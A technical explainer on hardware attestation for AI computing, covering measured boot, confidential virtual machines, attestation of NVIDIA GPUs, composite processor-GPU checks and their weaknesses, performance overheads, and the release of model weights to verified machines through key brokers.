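# Hardware attestation for AI workloads and the restriction of platforms that fail it

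## How a machine proves what it is running

Hardware attestation lets a computer prove to a remote party which chip it has and which software it started. A hardware component signs a statement of these facts, and the recipient checks the signature and the contents before trusting the machine with anything valuable. Network operators want this proof before they admit a device, and some websites use it to vet the security keys people log in with. The stakes are larger in AI because the machine may be about to receive a valuable model or a hospital's records.

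Much AI computing happens on servers that the people with a stake in it cannot see. A customer may send private data to a model in a rented data centre, a company may copy its model's weights (the numbers that training produced) onto another company's machines, or a regulator may want to know whether a cluster runs the software that its operator declared. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that on an ordinary cloud server, the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine among several virtual ones, can read and alter everything in a customer's memory. Providers use background checks and access audits to restrain their staff, but these do not remove the hypervisor's access. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) observes that others quite often suspect an organisation of running a different program from the one it claims to run.

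Attestation makes a difference only if somebody grants or withholds something according to the result. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry body behind many of the relevant standards, states that attestation has no effect on security if the results go into a log that nobody reads.

### The key in the chip

Every such proof starts from a component, called the root of trust, that the checker has to assume works correctly. It is usually built into the chip and holds a private key that ordinary software on the machine cannot read. The manufacturer adds a certificate, which is its signature over the matching public key, so that anyone who trusts the manufacturer can tell a genuine chip from an imitation.

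AMD's server processors, for example, each contain a small second processor that starts before the main cores and runs its own firmware, according to Asad and colleagues. AMD fuses secret values into each chip during manufacture, and the small processor derives its signing key from those secrets and the firmware's version numbers. The key therefore differs between chips, even if they run identical firmware, and changes when a chip's firmware changes. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key for the processor family, which signs the individual chip's certificate. A checker follows these signatures up to the root key. It should keep its own copy of the root key, because an attacker on the network could supply a false one if the checker downloaded it each time. An AI accelerator attached to the processor needs its own key and certificate.

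Nothing on the machine measures the root of trust. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) reference description published as RFC 9334, uses the term for components that a manufacturer has to vouch for because no evidence about them exists. A customer on AMD hardware therefore has to trust AMD's factories, key storage and firmware, and trust whoever houses the server not to attack it physically. Researchers have shown that both kinds of trust can fail on particular products.

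### Measured boot

A genuine chip can run any software, so the signature has to cover the software too. Computers start in stages, and in a measured boot each stage records a measurement of the next before handing over control. The measurement is a cryptographic hash, a fixed-length number that changes if a single byte of the measured component changes. With a good hash function, an attacker has no practical way to find a second file with the same hash. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the kernel, the core of the operating system.

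On many machines the measurements go into a register of a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that stores keys and boot records. Software cannot write a value of its choosing into that register. It can only extend the register, by this rule:

new value = H(old value || H(component))

Here H is the hash function and || means joining two values end to end. According to 3mdeb (2020), a company that works on boot firmware, extending is the only way to change the register apart from a reset. Arthur and Challener add in *Platform Configuration Registers* that nobody can remove a measurement, because the hash runs in only one direction. Malicious software that starts late in the boot can add measurements, but it cannot erase the one that records that it started.

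Real hashes are hundreds of bits long, but a toy version shows the mechanism. The toy hash joins two numbers and takes the remainder after division by 97. In this example, the firmware, bootloader and kernel have individual hashes of 12, 45 and 78, and the register starts at 00. The table shows the register's values during an approved boot and during one where somebody has altered the bootloader, changing its individual hash to 46.

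| Step | Approved boot | Altered bootloader |
|---|---|---|
| After reset | 00 | 00 |
| Firmware | 0012 leaves 12 | 0012 leaves 12 |
| Bootloader | 1245 leaves 81 | 1246 leaves 82 |
| Kernel | 8178 leaves 30 | 8278 leaves 33 |

The kernel is the same in both columns, but the final value differs because each step's result depends on the earlier steps. Order also matters. If the kernel came before the bootloader, the approved components would end at 96. The toy hash also shows why the real one has to be strong. After altering the bootloader, an attacker could bring the register back to 30 by substituting a kernel whose hash is 75, since 8275 leaves a remainder of 30. With a hash such as SHA-384, nobody knows how to find a component that does this.

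The machine keeps a log of the separate measurements because the checker cannot tell from the final value alone which component changed. The checker recomputes the chain from the log and compares the result with the register. The two will not match if the log has been edited.

The checker compares the final value with a reference value, the measurement it expects from approved software. To produce a reference value, as Asad and colleagues note, the builder has to be able to reproduce every component byte for byte, and a timestamp left inside a program is enough to spoil the match. The reference value must also account for settings. The documentation of systemd, which manages start-up on many Linux machines, lists among the measured items its bootloader's configuration file and, in some cases, the options passed to the kernel.

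### The signed report and the fresh number

A remote checker has little reason to trust the measurement until the root of trust signs it. The checker picks an unpredictable number, called a nonce, and sends it to the machine. The machine passes the nonce to its security hardware, which signs a report containing the measurement, the firmware versions and the nonce. The checker verifies the certificates, checks them against the manufacturer's revocation list and verifies the report's signature. It then examines the report's contents, because a valid signature shows that genuine hardware produced the report but not that the machine is running the right software.

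The nonce guards against replay. Without it, an operator could save a good report, install different software and send the old report to everyone who asked. A matching nonce shows that the hardware signed the report after the checker chose the number, but not when the measurements were taken. If the server has been running for months, they may be months old. Birkholz and colleagues also acknowledge that no protocol can eliminate the race condition, because the machine's state can change the moment after it signs.

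Two alternatives to the nonce are signed timestamps and an identifier that a central service broadcasts at intervals to all parties. Signed timestamps need a clock that the protected hardware can trust, which many designs lack. The broadcast identifier saves the checker from remembering a nonce for every machine, but an attacker who delays the broadcasts can pass off old evidence as fresh.

### Attester, verifier and relying party

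So far "the checker" has covered two jobs that often belong to different organisations. The IETF document separates them into the verifier and the relying party. The machine being checked is the attester, and it produces evidence, meaning the signed measurements and identity data. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values and issues a result. The relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the machine with something. In one of the document's examples, a manufacturer keeps its machine learning model encrypted on devices it has sold, and its server releases the decryption key only to a device that passes.

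The messages can travel by two routes. In the passport model, the machine sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and presents that result to the relying party. In the background-check model, the machine sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it unread to the verifier and gets the result back.

A machine can show the same passport to many relying parties, but the passport gets older, so each relying party has to decide how old a result it will accept. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), a draft IETF standard, lists the drawbacks of the background check. The relying party has to wait for an answer, a popular machine sends the verifier the same evidence repeatedly, and the relying party sees details that the machine's owner may consider private. For example, an attacker could use a list of firmware versions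 to work out which known flaws to try.

In both routes the relying party needs to trust only the verifier's signature, so it doesn't have to understand every manufacturer's format. But a customer who accepts results from a verifier run by the cloud provider is trusting the provider again, unless the verifier first proves by attestation what it is running, which the IETF document allows for. A relying party may also refuse a machine that passes. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same maker.

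### Recording what booted and hiding what runs

A TPM records measurements that other components supply. It does not hide the machine's memory from an administrator, so a customer could learn from a TPM that a server booted the approved software and still have no protection from the person who runs that server.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) addresses the second problem. It is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's owner and operating system. Some TEEs protect a single process or selected parts of an application. A confidential virtual machine protects a whole virtual computer, including its operating system. The processor encrypts the virtual computer's memory and hides it from the host. AMD's version is SEV-SNP, Intel's is TDX and Arm's is CCA. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) says these machines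 are attractive in practice because developers can run existing software in them without splitting it into protected and unprotected parts.

The measurement works on the same principle as in a TPM. While the host loads a confidential virtual machine on AMD hardware, the secure processor extends a hash chain with each page's contents, address, type and access permissions. The result identifies what the customer's virtual machine started with, regardless of what else the host is running. The same hardware enforces the virtual machine's isolation, so a valid report also shows that the isolation is in force. Voit and colleagues therefore treat a confidential virtual machine's signature as implying that its memory is hidden from the host, and they advise against basing any such claim on a TPM alone.

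The host still decides when the virtual machine runs, can stop it at any time, and can observe the timing of its operations. SEV-SNP does not guarantee availability, because no design can enforce it against whoever controls the machine's power supply.

### Ways to fail

A machine can fail attestation in at least six ways.

1. The hardware is unknown. Intel, for example, runs a registration service that rejects a server if it does not recognise one of the processors inside.
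2. The manufacturer has revoked the key. The signature still verifies as a matter of mathematics, so only a verifier that consults the revocation list will notice.
3. The firmware is out of date and has known flaws.
4. The measurement matches no reference value. Tampering can cause this, and so can a legitimate update whose new value nobody has given to the verifier.
5. The evidence is stale, because the nonce is wrong or the result has passed its permitted age.
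6. No answer arrives. The verifier may be unreachable, or the host may refuse to deliver the virtual machine's report.

A plain "fail" does not show why attestation failed, and the right remedy depends on the cause. The draft by Voit and colleagues therefore gives separate numeric codes to unrecognised hardware, an untrustworthy key, known vulnerabilities, unrecognised software in memory, a failed signature check and a malfunction in the verifier itself.

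Outdated firmware is the least clear-cut of the six. Intel assigns a platform one of seven statuses, from "UpToDate" to "Revoked", and several of those in between require judgement. For example, a fully patched server can miss the top status if its owner leaves on hyper-threading, which lets one processor core run two streams of instructions. When Intel publishes a fix, it offers verifiers two sets of reference data. The "early" set commonly reflects the fix from the day of public disclosure, and the default set commonly does so twelve months later. The delay exists because an immediate change could cut off a large share of users whose machines still await the update. As a result, a verifier using the default set can rate a server as up to date for about a year after the public has learned of a flaw that the server still has. Once a processor is past its servicing period and the next round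 of security updates arrives, Intel gives it no positive result at all.

Intel leaves the final decision to the relying party, which may accept an outdated machine if the missing fixes concern only very minor flaws. That seems right, since a hospital and a hobbyist face different risks, but it also means that the meaning of "passed attestation" depends on whose policy applied.

### What the machine loses

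Under the IETF document, the relying party treats a machine as non-compliant until an authentic, satisfactory result arrives, so a missing result has the same effect as a bad one. Security engineers call this failing closed. It stops an attacker from getting in by blocking the check, but an outage at the verifier can also halt compliant machines.

The consequences of a failure depend on what the relying party controls. A model owner can withhold the key to the encrypted weights, usually through a key broker, a service that gives keys only to machines that pass. A health service can withhold its records, a bank can refuse to transact with the machine, and a cloud operator can leave the server out of the pool that receives jobs. Network equipment can isolate the machine, or admit it with limited access or at a limited speed. The relying party can also report the failure. Voit and colleagues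 want every refusal to include reasons, so that the machine's owner has a chance to repair the fault.

The most severe response to a failed check is to disable the machine or stop its software. Birkholz and colleagues describe a hardware watchdog, a timer that forces a reboot if it receives no recent proof of the system's health. Normally, the wrong software has already run by the time anyone reads the report. On AMD hardware, a customer can prevent this by signing the expected measurement in advance, so that the secure processor aborts the launch if the actual measurement differs.

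False failures are especially expensive for AI hardware. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one bad signal can lead an operator to wrongly reject equipment worth millions, and that a large AI supercomputer has so little slack that widespread false failures would leave all of it idle. In the group's view, scrapping machines that fail attestation is defensible only if nearly all failures reflect real problems. Operators with less reliable checks will be tempted to override them, and each override could let through a machine that failed for good reason.

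### Identity and behaviour

Even when the check works perfectly, a launch measurement only identifies software. It does not show that the software is safe or that it will behave well later. Asad and colleagues describe this limit as "identity, not behavior". If a developer has hidden a back door in a program, the measurement will still match the program's reference value exactly. With closed-source software, the customer learns which file is running but has only the vendor's word for what it does.

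In a typical AMD launch, the measurement covers only the virtual machine's firmware, the kernel and its options, a small initial file system and the starting state of the processor. It leaves out disks that the system mounts afterwards and code that it downloads. If model weights are read from an ordinary disk after boot, swapping one model for another would not change the measurement. Designers can close part of this gap by having the measured software check what it loads. For instance, they can give the kernel a hash that covers an entire disk and have it check each block as it reads it. Whoever checks the measurement then has to know that the measured software does this.

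Attacks after launch are harder to catch. If an intruder exploits a bug in the running kernel, a new report with a new nonce will still carry the same launch measurement, because the virtual machine did start with the approved software. Checking more often therefore does not help.

Someone has to read the software to know what it does. The Trusted Computing Group argues that a hash becomes meaningful only once it is tied to evidence about the software, such as an audit or published code that outsiders can inspect. The group gives the difficult case of a state that compels a cloud provider to install a compromised build. The provider could list that build's hash as the approved value, and every server running it would pass attestation.

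## Checking the processor and the AI accelerator together

A confidential virtual machine protects data only inside the processor and the memory that the processor encrypts. Most AI computation runs on graphics processing units (GPUs) or other accelerators. A GPU has to hold the model and the user's data unencrypted in its own memory to work on them. A customer who checks only the processor learns nothing about the chip that will handle most of the data.

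NVIDIA introduced confidential computing on its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. In this mode, a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor controls the GPU, and the two encrypt the data they exchange over PCIe, the connection between a processor and its attached devices. The threat model covers attackers who control the host's operating system, replace the GPU's firmware, or move a GPU from one virtual machine to another. It does not cover loss of availability or attackers who cut open the chip package.

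NVIDIA publishes little about how this works inside the chip. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed much of it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). They added monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepted calls made by its closed software, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. Their server had eight H100s, but the software they had could attach only one at a time to a confidential virtual machine.

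### From power-on to a signed report

An H100 contains several small processors for security and management, separate from the units that do the arithmetic. Boot starts from code in read-only memory, which checks the signature on the firmware of the first of these small processors, the Foundation Security Processor. Some boards have an extra security chip that checks the same firmware again. The NVIDIA driver in the virtual machine then supplies more firmware. The Foundation Security Processor verifies the first piece, and that piece verifies the rest before it starts the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU from then on.

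These checks block firmware that NVIDIA has not signed. A remote party cannot observe the checks, so the GPU also measures its firmware and signs the measurements.

During manufacture, NVIDIA fuses a unique secret, called the Device Identity Key, into each GPU. The GPU combines this secret with firmware measurements to derive a second key pair, the attestation key, and signs reports with the private half. The identity key signs a certificate for the public half. AMD's processors derive their signing keys similarly, but use firmware version numbers instead of measurements. Gu and colleagues could not determine which of the GPU's small processors produces the report, because an NVIDIA talk named one and the patents named another. They think the difference doesn't matter for security, because both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip.

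A verifier has to follow five certificates from the report to NVIDIA's root. The GPU supplies the attestation and device identity certificates, and the driver supplies the provisioner, model and root certificates. The verifier replaces the driver's root certificate with its own copy. It checks each signature and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the certificates.

The verifier requests the report only after that. The report has 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also has a block that identifies the driver and firmware versions, which the verifier uses to fetch two signed lists of reference values from NVIDIA. One list covers the driver release and the other covers the VBIOS, the start-up firmware stored with the GPU. If any measurement differs from the allowed values, the GPU fails.

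The GPU does not check its driver, according to *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), an evaluation of H100s on Google Cloud by the security company CENSUS. The GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but the driver itself runs on the main processor. The driver's version number is therefore not evidence that the GPU has checked it. A malicious driver could interfere with the encrypted session between the two chips while the GPU's report still passed. The evidence from the processor's side therefore has to cover the driver, for example through a hash of the disk that holds it.

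### Who declares the GPU ready

A GPU that passes attestation can't be used until someone sets it to a state called READY. NVIDIA leaves this step to the user or to the software that manages the machine. On Google Cloud, the customer runs a command inside the virtual machine to do this after every reboot.

According to NVIDIA's release notes for Hopper, the GPU driver accepts no work until the attestation software or a user sets the ready bit. NVIDIA (2025) warns in its operations guide that if someone clears the bit after attestation, the driver fails to load and the only fix is to reset the whole virtual machine. A developer mode sets the bit automatically, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation.

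*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a stricter design in which the GPU itself withholds its session keys until attestation succeeds. This does not match NVIDIA's documents. The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret while the driver starts, before the verifier can collect the evidence, because the verifier needs a running driver.

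The READY state is a safeguard for the customer, implemented in the customer's own software. It helps prevent a job from starting before anyone has checked the GPU. But a user with administrator rights can set it without checking anything, and CENSUS observed that it does not appear in the attestation report. It therefore gives no assurance to a model owner who is sending weights to somebody else's virtual machine. That owner must choose its own verifier and withhold the decryption key until the verifier returns a good result.

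### NVIDIA's services and Intel's combined token

NVIDIA runs three attestation services. The Reference Integrity Manifest service distributes manifests, which are signed lists of reference values. The certificate status service reports whether certificates have been revoked. The Remote Attestation Service is a complete verifier that compares a GPU's evidence with the manifests.

A customer can run the comparison locally but still needs NVIDIA's manifests and revocation data. Outsiders cannot produce the reference values because most of the firmware is closed. The customer therefore trusts NVIDIA both to make the chip and to define which firmware is good, and often to judge the evidence as well.

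In a sample result from Intel (2026), the GPU's certificate chain expires on the last day of the year 9999, while the certificates behind the two manifests expire in 2027. Expiry would therefore never retire a leaked GPU key, which makes revocation important.

A customer who wants to check the processor and the GPU together can use composite attestation, one check that covers both. Intel offers it through a verifier called Trust Authority, in these steps:

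1. Software in the virtual machine collects a TDX report from the processor and, separately, evidence from the NVIDIA driver.
2. It sends both to Intel.
3. Intel checks the TDX report and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service.
4. NVIDIA returns a signed result. Intel checks the certificate behind it and copies the result into its own signed token, next to the findings about the processor.
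5. The relying party verifies Intel's token and applies its own policy.

One request can cover eight GPUs. The token gives a single pass or fail for all of them, followed by details for each, such as whether debugging is off, whether secure boot is on and which firmware version is present. Intel also supports checking the GPU alone, but warns that this is not a complete solution, because the virtual machine manages everything that flows to and from the GPU.

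If NVIDIA's service is down or too slow, Intel issues no token, even when the processor's evidence is valid. The nonce can also expire during a long delay, which forces the machine to start again. Intel recommends that production users supply an NVIDIA access key, because NVIDIA does not guarantee availability without one. Intel can also run a local verifier for the GPU evidence, which removes one call to NVIDIA during each check but still depends on NVIDIA's manifests and revocation service.

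### Two valid reports from two machines

A composite token contains two kinds of evidence, each with its own chain of signatures, and neither chain shows that the chips are in the same server. In Intel's sample, the results for the different GPUs carry the same nonce. This proves that the evidence is fresh but not that the chips are together, because the same nonce can be sent over a network to chips in different servers.

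Suppose an operator has two servers. The first runs a genuine confidential virtual machine but has no GPU in confidential mode. The second has a genuine GPU in that mode. The operator submits a processor report from the first together with a GPU report from the second, both with the right nonce. Every signature verifies, yet the virtual machine on the first server may send its data to an unprotected GPU. Intel's design allows for GPU evidence from a remote server. The GPU's driver has to run on the same server as the GPU, but the confidential virtual machine can be on a different one.

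Whether the substitution works depends on the software in the virtual machine. Approved software that requests a report from its own GPU, through an approved driver, normally submits that report rather than another machine's. A verifier can close most of the gap by checking the virtual machine's full measurements, including the driver. Checking only that the reports came from some genuine TDX machine and some genuine GPU is not enough. The measurements also don't help if the operator can forge the processor's report, which the TEE.fail attack made possible.

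When CENSUS tested Google Cloud in April 2025, Intel's composite method did not work there because of compatibility problems. CENSUS therefore built the link itself, writing a server program to run inside the confidential virtual machine and a client program for the customer. The client sends a nonce, and the server creates a new certificate and puts the certificate's hash and the nonce in the TDX report. After verifying the report, the client opens an encrypted connection and checks that the server presents the same certificate. This confirms that the client has reached the virtual machine described in the report.

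The GPU check then runs over that connection. The server program confirms that the GPU is READY and in confidential mode, not developer mode. It then obtains NVIDIA's signed result. The client checks this result against its policy and uploads the work through the same server.

The certificate ties the connection to the virtual machine, but the client still depends on the server program to tie the virtual machine to the GPU. The server program, not the client, picks the nonce for the GPU check, and the client has to trust that the result describes the GPU that will do the work. That trust is reasonable only if the TDX measurements cover the program and the driver, and the client knows what values to expect.

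CENSUS found that a client could know some of those values. It rebuilt an Ubuntu system image and predicted one of the boot measurements exactly, but did not attempt another that varies more between boots. Google provided a tool for reproducing the measurement of the virtual machine's firmware but did not provide the firmware's source code. CENSUS found no official way to rebuild the TDX module, the Intel software that isolates the virtual machines, and confirm its measurement.

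The evaluation also raised two concerns about Intel's role. According to CENSUS, Intel can derive the private key that certifies a machine's attestation key, so it could sign a false report without breaking the certificate chain. CENSUS calls this unlikely. The second, more practical concern is that a customer who reads only Intel's token is trusting Intel's online service to have copied and judged the evidence correctly. CENSUS found a bug during its tests that showed the service could fail to do this, and it recommends comparing the token with the original report.

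Industry standards may eventually move the link between virtual machine and GPU into hardware. Under the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), a trusted component on the processor's side checks a device's identity and measurements before the virtual machine decides whether to admit it. An admitted GPU could read the virtual machine's memory directly over an encrypted connection. This would make it much harder to substitute evidence from a GPU in another server. Intel and AMD have designed versions, but Gu and colleagues note that, as of NVIDIA's 590 driver, neither Hopper nor the newer Blackwell generation used them. Linux gained initial support for the link encryption and device authentication in February 2026.

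### What the host can still see

Until then, data passes through a staging area in ordinary memory that the host can read. The virtual machine and the GPU each encrypt or sign data before placing it there. They use 44 keys for different kinds of traffic, according to both the CENSUS and IBM studies.

The GPU also blocks most of the host's direct access to its control registers. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading about 4.2 million register positions on an H100. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero. Another 1,042 still returned values, and public documentation does not explain what all of them do.

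The same researchers then examined six paths between the virtual machine and the GPU. On the path that carries management commands, the GPU and driver encrypt the contents but leave the bookkeeping data readable and modifiable. A hostile host could observe the pattern of commands and might reorder, repeat or drop them. The instructions for erasing GPU memory are signed but not encrypted, and the completion signal is neither signed nor encrypted. In memory transfers handled by the management processor, timing revealed some information about size.

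The confirmed leaks involve metadata, timing and coordination signals, and Gu and colleagues conclude that most bulk transfers are secure. However, they could not fully check the path that carries users' data and model weights, because it runs through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, whose main components are closed-source. They could see which keys CUDA requested but could not confirm how it used them. They reported their findings to NVIDIA. These weaknesses would not cause attestation to fail, because they are part of the approved software.

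### From one GPU to a rack

The first Hopper releases allowed only one GPU per confidential virtual machine, and one GPU has too little memory for the largest models. NVIDIA later released Protected PCIe, a mode that gives one virtual machine all eight Hopper GPUs in a server and the switches that connect them. It encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs, but not traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs themselves, because encrypting that on Hopper would reduce performance too much. Someone who could tap the NVLink connections might read or change the data on them.

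Blackwell, the next generation, has encryption hardware for NVLink, and protection for a full eight-GPU Blackwell server is now shipping. Software support for multi-GPU use came after single-GPU support. NVIDIA's release notes for August 2025 list Blackwell only for single-GPU use. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later reported working systems with eight B200s and the 590 driver. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which covers its confidential container software, now lists both the B200 and B300 for multi-GPU use.

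Confidential mode limits how cloud providers can share GPUs among customers. The container software requires every GPU on a host to be in confidential mode and belong to the same virtual machine, so a provider cannot divide the server between customers. NVIDIA's operations guide also rules out Multi-Instance GPU, which splits one GPU among several users. CENSUS tried to turn on Multi-Instance GPU in Google's cloud and failed.

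GPUDirect RDMA lets a GPU exchange data with the network without going through the main processor, but the guide lists it as unsupported, so GPUs in different servers have to send their traffic by a slower route. The multi-GPU protection now available to customers therefore works best inside one server, while the largest training runs use many.

With Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, NVIDIA aims to extend the protection to a whole rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* names the platform alongside Hopper and Blackwell, but the list of supported hardware for confidential containers stops at Blackwell, so the rack-scale version is best treated as only announced. NVIDIA also makes the platform's processor, so a single manufacturer could vouch for both kinds of chip. That might simplify composite attestation, but it would concentrate more trust in one company.

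NVIDIA now describes three ways to deploy confidential computing, which protect against different people. Two isolate a virtual machine or a container from the host's software. The third is meant for AI labs that control a dedicated host and everything running on it. It keeps the infrastructure owner outside the trusted boundary but leaves the lab's own administrators inside. It would therefore give less assurance to a regulator worried about the lab than to a lab worried about the infrastructure owner.

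### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, measured how confidential computing affects performance on a server with Intel processors and eight B200s. They ran each job with it on and off, using the same machine and disks. The table gives results for several models. A token is a word or part of a word, and SGLang is a program for serving language models.

| Model and task | GPUs | Load and configuration | Cost of protection |
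|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, answering | 1 | 64 simultaneous requests, standard SGLang | 38.9% less output |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B, answering | 1 | 64 simultaneous requests, standard SGLang with overlap off | 1.7% less output |
| Qwen2.5-72B, answering | 1 | 1 to 32 requests, 1,024 tokens in and 256 out, patched SGLang | Within measurement noise |
| MiniMax-M2.7, answering | 8 | 32 requests, 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out, patched SGLang | 2.8% and 3.6% less output in two sessions |
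| MiniMax-M2.7, answering | 4 | Same as above | 1.5% less output |
| MiniMax-M2.7, answering | 8 | 32 requests, 1,024 tokens in and 256 out, patched SGLang | 14.4% less output |
| 41-billion-parameter model, training | 8 | 16-bit arithmetic | 13% longer per step |
| 41-billion-parameter model, training | 8 | 8-bit arithmetic | 24% longer per step |

Confidential computing adds almost no overhead to arithmetic, but it does slow communication. The range is wide because programs differ in how much they communicate.

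Each time the processor hands the GPU a job, the encrypted command path adds about 12 microseconds, raising the cost from 3.45 to 15.7. That sounds trivial, but generating text requires many small jobs. In a test with Qwen3.5-9B and eight requests at a time, the serving program submitted about 185 jobs for each step:

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

The measured step time grew from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, and the estimate accounts for nearly all of that 2.28-millisecond increase. Software can avoid most of the slowdown by bundling jobs. In a synthetic test, bundling a whole step into one submission cut the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

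The 38.9% loss has a related cause. Normally, SGLang copies each finished token back to the processor while the GPU works on the next one. In confidential mode, the copy blocks the next step, so the GPU has to wait. Nemotron lost little because its design prevents this overlap even outside confidential mode. The patch moves the copying to a separate worker so the GPU can continue.

NVLink encryption slows communication between GPUs, and software cannot remove this overhead. It reduced the bandwidth of direct transfers between GPUs by 11% to 18% and raised the delay for small writes from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. In MiniMax-M2.7, the exchange between GPUs that adds the most delay happens while they process the prompt. A long answer spreads that delay over more tokens, so the performance loss fell from 14.4% with short answers to about 3% with longer ones. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved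 the loss and kept 94% of the output.

NVIDIA reports up to 98% of normal performance for inference, which agrees with the better rows of the table, but a customer who installs unmodified software may get much lower performance. Asad and Grunseid summarise the training overhead as 10% to 13%, but that leaves out their own run with 8-bit arithmetic. They tested one server and did not measure the time taken by attestation, virtual machine start-up or traffic between servers. Single runs varied by about two percentage points, so small differences between rows mean little.

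### Attesting a GPU while it runs

Launch measurements do not detect attacks on running software, and GPU programs are also vulnerable to such attacks. Earlier research showed that carefully chosen input can overflow a GPU program's memory and make the program run code it should not.

*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) is designed to catch this by recording the path a program takes. The team, most of whom work at NVIDIA, first derives a map of the permitted jumps between blocks of code in each GPU program. While the program runs, added instructions record which blocks it enters, and a verifier compares the record with the map. GPUs run thousands of threads at once, too many to record one by one, but they run them in groups of 32 called warps. The active threads in a warp execute the same instruction at the same time, so one entry can stand for up to 32 threads.

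WarpGuard also records which GPU program the processor launched, where in the processor's code the launch occurred, and how many threads it used. WarpGuard gives the example of a robot that carries several approved vision models. An attacker might replace the robot's obstacle detector with another approved model that usually reports a clear path. Every file would still match its reference value, and each program would follow its own map. The verifier can detect the swap only if it knows which model should run at that point.

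The prototype runs on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small board for robots and other devices. The team reproduced a published attack on it, and the verifier detected the forbidden jump. Across eight AI models, recording every function entry made them 1.9 to 6.9 times slower, and recording every block made them 15.5 to 120 times slower. Lindenmeier and colleagues call the overheads moderate. That may be fair for a robot that has spare computing power and records only function entries, but a data centre that objects to losing 3% of its performance would not accept any of these slowdowns. Most of the slowdown comes from the general-purpose tools that insert the recording code. Hardware support could reduce it, but NVIDIA's GPUs have no publicly available equivalent of the tracing features in Intel and Arm processors.

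The prototype collects the processor's path but does not yet check it, and a person has to inspect the launch records by hand. It cannot handle GPU programs that AI frameworks compile while they run, because no map of them exists in advance. It identifies GPU programs with FNV-1a, a fast hash not designed to resist deliberate forgery, so a finished version would need a stronger one.

WarpGuard also assumes that the operating system, the drivers and CUDA are uncompromised, so on a rented server it would need something like a confidential virtual machine's measurements to verify them. Its most awkward weakness is that it keeps the GPU's records in memory that the monitored program can write to, so a hijacked program could erase evidence of the hijacking before the processor collects it. Frequent collection and hard-to-guess memory addresses make this harder, but Lindenmeier and colleagues acknowledge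 that the protection is only probabilistic.

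## Releasing model weights only to verified machines

A model owner who sends weights to somebody else's servers can encrypt them first and withhold the decryption key. The servers can store the encrypted file, known as ciphertext, but cannot run the model without the key. A key broker gives a machine the key only after the machine passes attestation.

Releasing weights only to verified machines suits companies that want to run a proprietary model next to their own private data. According to NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, the model's owner worries that an administrator will copy the weights, the customer worries that its data will leak, and whoever runs the servers worries that the model's software is malicious. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design study by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular),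 applies the same method to weights that an AI lab places with a cloud provider or on a customer's premises.

### From encrypted file to running model

NVIDIA's design uses Confidential Containers, an open-source project that runs packaged programs, called containers, inside confidential virtual machines. It works with Kubernetes, which many companies use to assign containers to servers. Kubernetes groups containers that run together into a pod. Ordinary pods on a server share its operating system kernel, but here each pod gets its own small virtual machine. The key broker is part of a package called Trustee, which also contains a verifier and a store of reference values. The first general release of NVIDIA's version came in May 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*.

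A successful key release has seven steps:

1. The model owner encrypts the weights, publishes the encrypted file and gives the key to the broker.
2. The server starts a confidential virtual machine, which downloads the encrypted file into its protected memory.
3. An agent, a small program inside the virtual machine, contacts the broker. The broker replies with a nonce and a session identifier.
4. The agent generates a new key pair inside the virtual machine. It collects evidence from the processor and the GPU and sends it to the broker with the public key.
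5. The broker forwards the evidence to the verifier, which can pass the GPU's part to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service. The verifier issues a signed token that grades the machine.
6. The agent asks for the key to the weights. The broker applies the owner's policy to the token and, if the policy allows, wraps the key, which means encrypting it so that only the private key from step 4 can open it.
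7. The agent unwraps the key, and the container decrypts the weights in protected memory.

The project's specification, *KBS Attestation Protocol*, defines error 401 for a machine without a valid session and 403 for a machine with a valid session but no right to the key. Until its session expires, a machine that passes attestation can request more keys without repeating the process.

The weights have to fit on the GPUs the virtual machine controls. In May 2026, the supported version of this software that Red Hat sells allowed only one confidential GPU per pod. That rules out the largest models, although NVIDIA's hardware can protect eight GPUs together.

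### Why the broker wraps the key

The agent and the broker already communicate over HTTPS, the encryption that protects ordinary websites. HTTPS lets the agent confirm that it has reached the right broker, but it doesn't let the broker confirm that the other end of the connection is inside a TEE. The host carries all of the virtual machine's network traffic, so without wrapping, a malicious host could submit a genuine virtual machine's evidence over its own connection and receive the key.

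To prevent this, the agent has the processor include a hash in its signed report:

report data = H(nonce, public key, GPU evidence)

If the evidence passes, the broker creates a one-time key and replies with two pieces of ciphertext:

A = the one-time key, encrypted with the virtual machine's public key

B = the key to the weights, encrypted with the one-time key

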